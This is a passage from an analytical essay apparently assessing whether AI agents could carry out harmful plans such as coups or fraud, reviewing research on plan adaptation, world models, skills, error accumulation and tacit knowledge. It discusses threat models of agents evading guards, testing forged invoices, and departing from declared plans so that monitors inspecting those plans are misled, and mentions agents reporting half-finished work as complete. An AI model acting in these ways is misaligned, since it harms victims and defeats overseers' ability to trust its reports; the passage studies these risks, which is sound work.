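To count as a success, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 on each of four criteria: whether the tools are likely to be in the house, whether they would physically have the intended effect, whether the whole plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. Language models assign the scores, which Liu and colleagues found agreed well with people's ratings.

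| Model | Final plan satisfied every constraint | Final plan also scored well enough to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 43% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 68% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 14% |

Most models could find a plan that broke none of the rules, but many of those plans were not good enough. Scores were lowest on whether the plan would achieve the goal and whether the tools would have the intended effect. Both depend on what would happen if somebody carried out the plan, so this is some evidence that adaptation needs prediction.

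Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied the constraints more often than any other model but succeeded in only about a third of the tasks. The same model beat the best search program in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, where the rules of each puzzle were complete and explicit. It seems to adapt plans much better when it doesn't have to supply the physics itself.

However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Gemini's average score for achieving the goal was 4.06, just above the pass mark, so slightly more lenient judges could have passed many more of its plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The strongest models tested are no longer the leading ones, and newer models may well do better.

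Liu and colleagues tried two ways of helping the models. One was to repeat all the known constraints at every turn. This made the models better at satisfying the constraints but raised the success rate by less than 3% for three of the four, so forgetting the constraints was not the main problem.

They also told models which of the four questions a failed plan had scored badly on, and let them revise it up to six more times. The success rate rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 20% for two models and 40% for two others. When the models fixed one weakness, they often broke a constraint that the earlier plan had satisfied. They failed to check their revisions against the constraints, even though these were already in the conversation.

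The most successful models also ran into more new constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may be better at coming up with different plans after a setback, although a longer plan that uses more objects would also run into more constraints. Trying many different plans works well here because mistakes carry no penalty and the model learns exactly which constraint it has violated, which a suspicious guard would not tell it.

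## Does an agent with written instructions still gain from predicting outcomes?

If the borrowed-plan reply is right, an agent with good written instructions should have little need for simulation. Researchers can test this by checking whether an agent that already has instructions succeeds more often when it is also shown what each possible action would lead to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran this test in November with agents that operate ordinary desktop software. Once an agent had a tutorial, seeing the outcomes added almost nothing. But the agents were also bad at using what they saw, which makes the result harder to interpret.

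Earlier programs that learned from manuals could not have been tested this way, because they needed simulation or practice to use the text at all.

### Programs that read the manual

Civilization II is a strategy game in which players build cities, develop technology and fight for control of a map. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) gave a program the game's official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. One of them advises building a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it.

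At first the program could match only 135 of the manual's 3,638 different words to labels in the game. It learned the rest by running 500 simulated games from the current position before each move, stopping each one after 20 steps and comparing its score with its opponent's. During these games it learned which sentence of the manual was most relevant to a position, and which words went with which features of the game. If the games went better when settlers irrigated land near a city, for example, it strengthened the connection between the word "irrigate" and that action. It then made the move with the best average result and started learning from scratch for the next move.

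The program won 65.4% of full-length games against the game's built-in opponent, while the best version without the manual won 31.5%. In games that the researchers cut off after 100 steps, the program won 26.1% without the manual, 40.3% with a copy of the manual whose words they had shuffled, and 53.7% with the real manual. So about half of the improvement probably came from the larger network that the program used to read the text, rather than from the advice.

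The manual also helped only early in the game. A version that stopped consulting it after 50 steps won 53.3% of the shorter games, nearly as many as the full program. Branavan and colleagues compare this to the opening books that chess players study, which only cover the moves up to a playable position. Moltke expected a war plan to stop being useful at about the same stage, because of the enemy. The manual stops being useful because it is written for new players and covers little of the later game.

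In this program, the text guided the simulation but could not have replaced it. Branavan and colleagues explain that a manual gives general advice and may describe several strategies for different circumstances, so it can't be "interpreted directly into a policy", which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation.

*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used manuals in a similar supporting role for old Atari games. A language model read extracts from the manual and answered questions such as whether the player should hit a ghost to win. Depending on the answer, each touch of a ghost added or subtracted five points, which gave the learning program much earlier feedback on its play. The program still had to learn the game through practice. In a version of tennis that revealed the score only at the end, four learning programs each scored −23 without the manual and between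 −6 and 0 with it.

*Policy Learning from Tutorial Books via Understanding, Rehearsing and Introspecting* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used football coaching books to produce training data. A language model turned the books' paragraphs into three kinds of notes: what a player should do, what tends to happen next, and which results are good. Language models then used these notes to simulate stretches of play, one action and one new situation at a time. The researchers trained a small network on the simulated play, with a penalty where the predictions were uncertain, because the simulation could be wrong.

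The small network beat a football simulator's built-in teams in 37% of games, compared with 6% for a GPT model that chose the actions itself. Apart from a small set of real starting positions, the network learned without any contact with the simulator. The method still depended on simulation, but its world model came from the books instead of real experience.

An agent could also use human writing to simulate outcomes, which the borrowed-plan reply leaves out. A coaching book describes how defenders react as well as what an attacker should do, and a military history describes the enemy's moves as well as the general's. How well the simulation works depends on the text, and books about football are probably more reliable than books about coups.

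### A tutorial and a view of the future

A current language model can already interpret words like "river", so it can follow a manual without first playing thousands of games. Researchers can therefore add the tutorial and the look-ahead separately. Several recent systems had combined the two, and their developers reported better results, but they had not compared these systems with versions that lacked only the look-ahead. Nguyen and colleagues made that comparison.

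Their agents work from screenshots and respond with clicks and keystrokes. At each step, a model called the *policy* uses the screenshot to propose three possible actions, such as opening a menu. A *judge*, which is the same model with different instructions, picks one of them. Another model works out where to click. The policy and the judge can both read a tutorial for the task.

Before the judge chooses, the researchers can show it a rollout of each action. They used two kinds:

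- In a *predicted* rollout, the language model describes in words what the screen would show after the action.
- In an *oracle* rollout, the judge sees real screenshots of the future. The researchers copied the whole virtual machine (a computer that runs as a program inside another computer), carried out each action on its own copy and recorded what happened.

A rollout could run for up to three steps, with the policy choosing the later ones. The agent then took only the first step on the main machine and repeated the whole procedure. The copies behaved differently from the main machine less than 1% of the time, mostly because of changes such as new advertisements on a web page, so the oracle acts as a nearly perfect world model. If it doesn't help an agent, a more accurate world model won't either.

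The main test had 360 everyday tasks, such as turning the slide numbers in a presentation red. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, succeeded within 50 steps.

| What the agent used | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Policy and judge | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Policy, judge and predicted rollouts of one step | 48.2% | 54.0% |
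| Policy, judge and predicted rollouts of two steps | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Policy, judge and oracle rollouts of one step | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Policy, judge and oracle rollouts of two steps | 50.6% | 57.7% |
| Policy, judge and oracle rollouts of three steps | Not tested | 58.0% |

With a tutorial and a judge, the agent succeeded in 57.4% of tasks. When it also had three steps of perfect foresight, the rate was 58.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The agent did somewhat worse with predicted rollouts than without them, partly because the model described screens that would never have appeared.

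Looking ahead helped the agent more when it had no tutorial. Without one, two-step oracle rollouts raised success by 3.2 points, or by 4.2 points when the agent had only 15 steps. But giving the tutorial to the policy and the judge raised success by 10 points, about three times the 3.2-point gain from the rollouts.

The other two models showed the same pattern. The strongest, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 65.7% of tasks on its own, 71.0% with a tutorial and a judge, and 72.3% when three-step oracle rollouts were added to both.

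### Flying to Neptune

Nguyen and colleagues ran another 169 tasks in specialised scientific software, which the models knew less about. Tutorials made a bigger difference on these tasks. Qwen3.8-27B went from 29.0% on its own to 48.3% with a tutorial and a judge. Three-step oracle rollouts brought it to 49.9%, but this further gain was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

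The average gain was small, but some programs showed larger effects, in both directions. Two-step oracle rollouts raised success from 41.4% to 54.5% in Celestia, an astronomy program, but lowered it from 28.2% to 16.7% in Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. Each program had only about 30 tasks, so chance may explain part of these changes.

In one Celestia task, seeing outcomes in advance made up for a flaw in the written instructions. The agent had to fly to Neptune in at most five steps. Its tutorial listed three equivalent options after selecting Neptune in a list: press G, right-click or double-click. But pressing G works only after a click on the main view, which this part of the tutorial left out. The agent without rollouts pressed G, which made the list jump to Gonggong, a dwarf planet, and it ran out of steps before trying the alternatives. The agent with oracle rollouts tried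 all three on copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click worked, and finished in four steps.

The missing click is the same kind of gap as Colonel Canlas's missing technicians. Another language model wrote the tutorial and included the click in two alternative methods further down, but not in this one. Finding the gap took a trial, not an understanding of keyboard focus, and the agent without rollouts could also have found it with more than five steps. In a case like this, look-ahead mainly prevents failed attempts, which matters most where a failure would alert a guard.

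### Why perfect foresight helped so little

The tutorial may already have contained what the rollouts would have shown, or the judge may have been unable to use the rollouts. Only the first explanation clearly supports the borrowed-plan reply.

Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause. In all of them, the judge had seen oracle rollouts. Most often, the agent mistook a screen showing an incomplete task for success and stopped. The next most common problem was that the judge couldn't tell what remained to be done, and it often repeated actions that had failed. In one case, the judge looked at a programming workspace containing unwanted folders and concluded that everything was in order.

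The oracle did only the predicting part of simulation. The judge still had to identify the result closest to the goal, and it was bad at that. Huang and colleagues similarly found that, on their planning questions, models could be good at working out the next step but poor at judging what was reachable from it.

This favours the explanation that the judge used the predictions badly. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the same judge did gain from two-step rollouts when it had no tutorial. Probably the tutorial made some of the foresight redundant, and the judge failed to make good use of much of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Cheng Qian and others, who found that agents in embodied tasks gained nothing from a perfect world model, again because they used it badly.

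A better judge might therefore gain more from rollouts even when it has a tutorial. All three models in the experiment are fairly small and come from the same family, and the researchers had not trained any of them to judge rollouts. The largest current models can work out long plans even with all the names scrambled, so they may well be better at judging rollouts too.

### What the experiment leaves open

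The tutorials were unusually good. For 110 of the everyday tasks, a person found a tutorial on the web and confirmed that it worked by following it to the end. For the other 250 everyday tasks and all the scientific tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote a tutorial after seeing the agent's instructions and opening screen. Gemini had therefore done much of the work of adapting the advice to the task before the agent started. In a sample of 20 tasks with both kinds of tutorial, a reviewer preferred Gemini's in 17, largely because it named the files and objects on the screen.

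The human-written tutorials test borrowing better, since most of them explain a feature in general and leave the agent to apply it. On those 110 tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded 63.8% of the time on its own, 74.5% with a tutorial and a judge, and 75.3% when three-step oracle rollouts were added to both. So foresight added little even when the agent had to adapt the instructions itself. But somebody had already checked that each tutorial led to success, which hasn't been done for a coup handbook.

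Three steps is also a short way to look ahead. A three-step rollout won't reveal a mistake that causes trouble only twenty steps later. The agent also saw the real result of every action before choosing the next one and could undo most mistakes, so it could often use feedback where another planner would need foresight. And it worked in software such as spreadsheets, where no opponent adapts to its actions.

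A model can still predict outcomes without the rollouts. A judge that reads "press G to travel to the planet" may predict what the screen will show, just as some chess networks look ahead without a separate search program. The experiment therefore tests whether *explicit* simulation adds anything, but it can't show that the agent made no predictions.

This is a problem for both sides. A defender of borrowing can't use these agents as proof that a plan needs no foresight. But a sceptic who explains their success by prediction inside the model has to give up step 3 of the argument, the claim that language models cannot simulate. The sceptic's better answer is that step 2 was about situations with no precedent, and a task with its own tutorial has a clear one.

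### Instructions that cover a whole class of tasks

Strategy writing is more like a general procedure than a tutorial for one task. Developers now give agents general procedures in the form of *skills*, which are folders of written instructions for a type of job, often with example files or short programs the agent can run. People had published about two million skills by spring 2026.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help. The researchers collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a human specialist at least an hour, and 28 would take more than four hours. Contributors had to write each skill for a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task. The agent had to recognize for itself that a skill was relevant. A program checked the agent's work.

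Li and colleagues ran the tasks on 18 configurations, each combining a language model with the software that connects it to its tools. Average success rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On one task, detecting intruders in a network, success rose from zero to 81.5%.

Skills helped most in natural science, where success rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and much less in software engineering, where it rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. Li and colleagues think this is because the models' training data already covers programming well. If so, a written procedure helps most when the model has not already learned one in training.

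This is strong evidence that agents can adapt a general procedure to a particular case. It is weaker evidence about how they do it, because the experiment did not vary how much the agents looked ahead. The agents could also run commands and see the results as they went. Many of the most useful skills included programs with sensible default settings, so the agents borrowed some of the execution as well as the plan.

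Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. The researchers read the failures and found skills that prescribed a needlessly complex method, replaced a better approach the agent would otherwise have taken, or told it to use a tool it couldn't get working. In each case the skill described one correct method without stating when to use it or what to do if it was too difficult. Doctrine manuals have the same fault when they state a rule without its conditions.

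Written instructions, or skills, of short or normal length raised success by about 20 points, while comprehensive documentation raised it by 0.7. Different tasks came with different skills, so length may not be the cause of this difference. If length is the cause, giving an agent the whole of *On War* would be a poor way to help it.

### Where good instructions come from

In three configurations tested by Li and colleagues, agents did worse with skills, or written instructions, that they wrote themselves than with none. Each agent wrote skills for the task and then used them, and success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills. Skills written by people raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

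Some agents never opened the skills they had prepared, and some put effort into writing skills when they needed that effort for the task. Others followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong. The first two problems reflect poor organisation more than a lack of knowledge, so the experiment makes the models seem less knowledgeable than they were. The result also varies between models. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that self-written skills lowered Claude Opus 4.6's success on SkillsBench from 25.5% to 23.9%, but raised GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 32.2%.

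Still, training on much of the relevant writing evidently doesn't ensure that a model will turn it into a usable procedure. This matters for the borrowed-plan reply, whose second condition is that the model has absorbed the plans. Having the right text at hand may be much more useful than having trained on it.

The results changed when researchers let agents revise their instructions after trying them out. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) started from a skill with no task-specific advice. One agent attempted the task, and a second agent read the record of the attempt, worked out what had gone wrong and rewrote the skill. An automatic checker scored the new version, and a separate reviewer rejected superficial changes. By default, the second agent could try up to four new versions. The second agent also followed a written procedure for improving skills, which it had earlier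 revised in the same way.

The table gives the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Skills the agent used | All tasks | Mathematics (5 tasks) | Cybersecurity (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.0% | 51.4% |
| Written by the agent beforehand | 42.9% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| Written by people | 56.4% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| Revised automatically after trials | 60.7% | 92.0% | 51.4% |

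The revised skills beat the human-written ones overall, 60.7% to 56.4%. They were far ahead in mathematics but did no better than having no skill in cybersecurity. The human-written skills also remained ahead in natural science and finance. These differences are only suggestive because each field had so few tasks, but they fit the idea that human writing contains some knowledge an agent can't easily find in a few attempts.

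The comparison also isn't quite even, because people wrote their skills for a general class of problems without seeing how this agent failed, whereas the automatic method could tailor its skills to the agent's mistakes. More attempts at revision raised the agent's success rate, which on a selected group of tasks was 12.5% with no skill, 47.5% after one attempt and 82.5% with a limit of eight.

Yan and colleagues combined borrowing with practice. Their system searched the web for documentation, wrote skills from it, and then made up tests from facts it could look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It revised the skills up to three times without seeing the real checks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 43.6% of tasks with the revised skills, compared with 44.5% with skills written by people. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 42.1% and 44.8%.

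These systems improve their plans much as CHEF improved its recipes, by running them and finding out what went wrong. Accurate predictions could prevent some failed runs, but the systems did well without a separate world model because they could fail and try again. They also needed a reliable way to tell success from failure, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where a program can score the result. An agent preparing a fraud could test its forged invoices against a copy of the victim's accounting software, but it couldn't test in the same way whether an accountant might telephone the supplier to check.

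## Why do agents fail at plans they already know?

Agents often fail even when they have good instructions. On SkillsBench, they failed about half the tasks despite having procedures that people had written for that type of task.

Suppose the traveller to Paris follows the colleague's advice and still misses the flight. Small mistakes may have added up, such as a wrong turn and then a misread sign. Or the traveller may have known that the airport train splits in two halfway, but sat in the wrong half. Or the colleague may have always sat at the front out of habit and never mentioned the split, which is the only case where better advice would have helped.

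### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent carries out each step of a plan correctly with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The agent gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through H steps with probability p to the power H. To find how long a plan it can finish with a chance of success s, set pᴴ = s and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

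H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length. The table shows how quickly it grows.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% cuts the error rate to a tenth, so an agent can manage a plan ten times as long. The last column matters when failure is unacceptable. An agent that needs a 90% chance of success can manage a plan less than a sixth as long as one that accepts even odds.

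The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever has happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They note that LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk when he argued that errors accumulate. One of his slides was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model produces text one piece at a time). The same arithmetic also means that once accuracy is high, small improvements let an agent complete much longer tasks.

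An agent can also get further by correcting its mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do any damage, it can go as far as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. This works for a traveller who gets off at the wrong station and can catch the next train, but not for a plotter who telephones the wrong colonel, because the call can't be taken back.

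### When the plan leaves nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues also measured execution by itself, giving each model the plan and all the knowledge the task required. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was a series of these words, which the model received one per turn. Each turn, the model looked up the word's number and added it to a running total.

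In one test, seven models with 4 to 32 billion weights had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have to have been about 95% or lower on every turn, including the first, so the model must have been getting worse as it went along.

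Part of the decline came from the growing length of the transcript. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcript so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. The more mistakes they planted, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean transcript, but they too got worse after a faulty one.

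This makes sense if a model continues a text in keeping with what came before. After a transcript full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. A model can drift into playing a character from a story in much the same way.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals helped much less. Some used up their available text on rechecking, and others made new arithmetic errors while looking for old ones.

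Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one answer. When given a whole list of words to add up at once, models that answered directly could handle no more than about six words with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

Adding numbers is far simpler than anything a real agent does, and most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this pure form may now be rare. But Sinha and colleagues reviewed by hand the records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks, and roughly estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating a mistake until the run failed.

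Agents have become much more dependable since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of software task a leading model could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who survey 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap*, describe the growth as roughly exponential but doubt how well it carries over to messier work. They add that agents may fail at long tasks in ways that short tests can't reveal, such as losing track of an earlier decision or reporting a half-finished job as complete. A 141-hour Minecraft test produced an odder case. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system, but after a monster blew up its character it grew potatoes for hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

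### Knowing a rule and breaking it

In NetHack, a computer game from the 1980s, the player explores an underground maze of more than 50 levels to find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. The maze is different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start again from the beginning. People can take years to master the game, and its fans have written a great deal about how to play.

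Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, had language models play NetHack and found that they failed to act on much of what they could say about the game. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it said this was dangerous when asked. Models also walked out of the maze shortly after the start, which ends the game, even though they predicted this in a separate conversation. Paglieri and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 1.5% of the way through the game on average.

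However, asking a model directly about rotten food also gives it a hint, like the one that helped people connect the general's story with the tumour puzzle. Without a hint, a model may know the rule about food but have nothing in the game to remind it at the right moment. A missing hint doesn't explain every failure, because some models died from overeating even though their instructions warned against it, just as models in AdaPlanBench broke constraints already in the conversation. The agents could also see only their last 16 observations, which may have made the game harder.

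In a stricter test, from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote down the right answer immediately before acting. The task was a *bandit problem*, in which the player has 50 presses to earn as much money as possible from a row of buttons. Each button pays out random amounts, and some pay more on average than others. With each press, the player chooses between the best button found so far and a new one that might pay more.

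A standard method, called upper confidence bound or UCB, gives every button a score. One common version is

score = m + √(2 ln(t) / n)

Here m is the button's average payout so far, n is how many times the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. The player presses each button once, then always picks the one with the highest score.

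The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. More often (58%), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, so forgetting the method can't explain the failure.

Making the model try every button at the start helped the most and brought the version with 27 billion weights close to the standard method. Further training that rewarded smaller Gemma models for their earnings also helped and led them to explore more. So the gap seems to come partly from training. Learning to predict text teaches a model to write a correct explanation but may do little to connect that explanation to its next action. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, mostly pressed whichever button appeared most often in its transcript,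 however little that button earned, which looks a lot like self-conditioning.

All of these models are small and old by current standards. How well newer models play NetHack depends heavily on the software around them. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 models with two sets of controls. The first was the game's basic commands, such as taking a single step. The second was 78 ready-made programs for jobs such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. These programs return control to the model if something unexpected happens.

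Average progress through the game was 0.69% with the basic commands and 1.98% with the programs. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth level in 3% of games with the commands and 84% with the programs. It still had to decide what to do and when with the programs, so much of its trouble with the basic commands must have been in carrying out small steps. The comparison slightly favors the programs, though, because they also contain their writers' knowledge of the game.

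In the same month, GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns on a public server, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026), a hobbyist's account. The model wrote its own interface, with helper programs for the tedious parts and files for memory, although Kenny had thought in January that a person would have to design the ideal interface by hand. The model could also consult the game's source code.

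If any mistake in those 37,140 turns would have been fatal, the model would have needed about 99.998% accuracy per turn to have an even chance of winning. Presumably the model made many mistakes and recovered from them, and its helper programs could handle several turns at a time. Code is also a good remedy for unused knowledge. A program can check how old the food is before every meal, without relying on the model to recall the rule each time.

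Results in other games have also risen quickly. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that leading models could barely beat that card game a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of the time on the easiest setting and up to 20% on the hardest.

### Declaring one plan and carrying out another

An agent can also write down a plan and then depart from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with three models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has chores in a simulated house, SWE-bench Verified has bugs in real software, and WebArena and Mind2Web have tasks on websites. Each agent wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, with the plan in its input but nothing to enforce it. A program checked whether every step of the plan appeared among the agent's actions in the right order, allowing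 other actions in between.

Agents kept to the plan in anywhere from 12% of runs (Gemma-4-26B on software bugs) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena). They kept to longer plans much less often, as in the Qwen3.6-35B runs.

| Benchmark | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
| ALFWorld | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
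| SWE-bench Verified | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

If an agent were equally likely to follow every step of a plan, doubling the plan's length would square the share of runs that followed it all the way through. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Mind2Web roughly fit this rule between the first column and the third. On WebArena, the rule predicts about 35% for the third column, but the actual figure was half that. The share fell even faster on ALFWorld. The drops on WebArena and ALFWorld are what we would expect if agents became less likely to follow each step as they went along, but they don't prove it, because longer plans may belong to harder tasks.

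Leaving a plan can be the right thing to do. A traveller who hears about a taxi strike on the way downstairs should not stand at the taxi rank because the plan says so. It is therefore more informative to ask whether agents do better when software holds them to a plan. Oota and colleagues wrote programs that enforced four ways of planning:

- following a fixed plan to the end
- revising the remaining steps after each one
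- splitting the task between several workers
- carrying out several candidate plans and keeping the most promising attempt.

These programs raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the ordinary loop. Some of the gain on ALFWorld may come from extra attempts rather than from discipline, because the last of the four methods worked best there. The models also chose poorly among the methods. On every benchmark, each model would have done better by always using its single best method.

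It therefore looks like fairly simple software can reduce unfaithful execution. Developers can add this software from outside, and an agent that can write its own interface for NetHack could probably write it too. Until such software is in place, someone who inspects an agent's declared plan for signs of danger can't assume that the agent will follow it.

### What nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. The best-known demonstration of how much it matters in science is the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The physicists were experts and had access to articles describing the laser.

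Collins found that no laboratory got the laser to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who changed jobs. Even contact didn't guarantee success. Collins later watched a physicist who had already built one such laser struggle to get a second one to work.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret, because the laboratories were rivals and scientists might answer a question truthfully without volunteering anything more. But the builders also did some things right without realising they mattered. The early builders didn't know that the wire connecting a capacitor to the laser's upper electrode had to be short. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got a short wire by accident. Somebody working from a circuit diagram had no reason to keep the wire short, because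 the diagram shows what connects to what but not the distances.

In 2001 Collins described a harder case. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, and for about twenty years Western laboratories could not match the result. A group in Glasgow matched it after working alongside one of the Russians.

This kind of gap is worse than Colonel Canlas's missing technicians, because a model could fill in the technicians from other texts, but nobody had written about the wire. A training corpus contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth recording, so a larger corpus from the same people would have the same gap.

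People do sometimes write down tacit knowledge. Collins published the detail about the wire, so a model can now learn it from his books. Borrowing should therefore work better for old techniques than for new ones, because people have had decades to discover the old techniques' hidden requirements. Some skills may never be written down, such as an experienced plotter's sense of which officer is wavering.

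### Filling the gaps by trying

The laser builders struggled even though they could tell whether the laser worked and could try as often as they liked, because a failure didn't show which part was at fault. Suppose twenty details could each be right or wrong. A builder who can test each detail separately needs only twenty tests, while one who can only test the whole machine has about a million combinations to try. CHEF could repair its fallen soufflé because its simulated kitchen recorded what each step caused.

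The closest test of how agents perform when they lack strategic knowledge comes from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July on agents that played the game up to 30 times in a row. They had the rules and could take notes, but the internet has little useful advice on how to play this version well. Their score was the number of objectives they completed, out of 21.

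The agents did not improve with practice. They kept taking on too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. The two best models took on 2.1 points per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The agents also kept building similar decks of cards instead of experimenting.

Epoch AI then gave the agents all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, while that player could complete 20. They seem not to have used all of the advice. A later version of the guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take, helped more, so the first guide was also incomplete. An expert who tries to write down everything useful will still leave things out, as Collins would have predicted.

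Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two. Other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average beaten the median human player. Astra worked out how to use one card to avoid much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the same card without seeing its full potential. The top human player had also found the trick, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. Astra didn't get the idea from the rulebook or from anyone's advice, so it didn't borrow that part of its plan.

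Better records help agents learn from their attempts. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a coding agent that can search a complete log of its past play. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, the log raised scores by 15.7 to 21 percentage points. Searching a log is easy for a program, and more reliable than having a model summarise its own history as it goes.

But the information has to come from outside the model. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rechecking it without external evidence. The laser builders would not have learned about the wire by thinking longer, unless they had thought to calculate its electrical effect.

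An agent could also ask someone who knows, as the British physicists did. It can write to an expert, or hire one, as GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit. But visits were so useful in the laser case because a visitor could pick up details that neither side knew were important, whereas an expert answering messages will mention only what seems worth mentioning. Photographs or a video call might reveal a short wire, but they would help less with a coup, where the missing knowledge is about people. An insider has had years to learn which fellow officers would obey. An agent would have to find out by approaching them, and any of them could report it.

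## What do models do with strategic writing in crises and military planning?

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so writing about nuclear strategy is almost entirely theory. A model can learn from it how strategists think a crisis should go, but not how one went. Armies, by contrast, have done ordinary military planning for centuries and have set out the procedure in their doctrine. Researchers have recently tested language models on both.

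### Two nuclear powers and a ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played every rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

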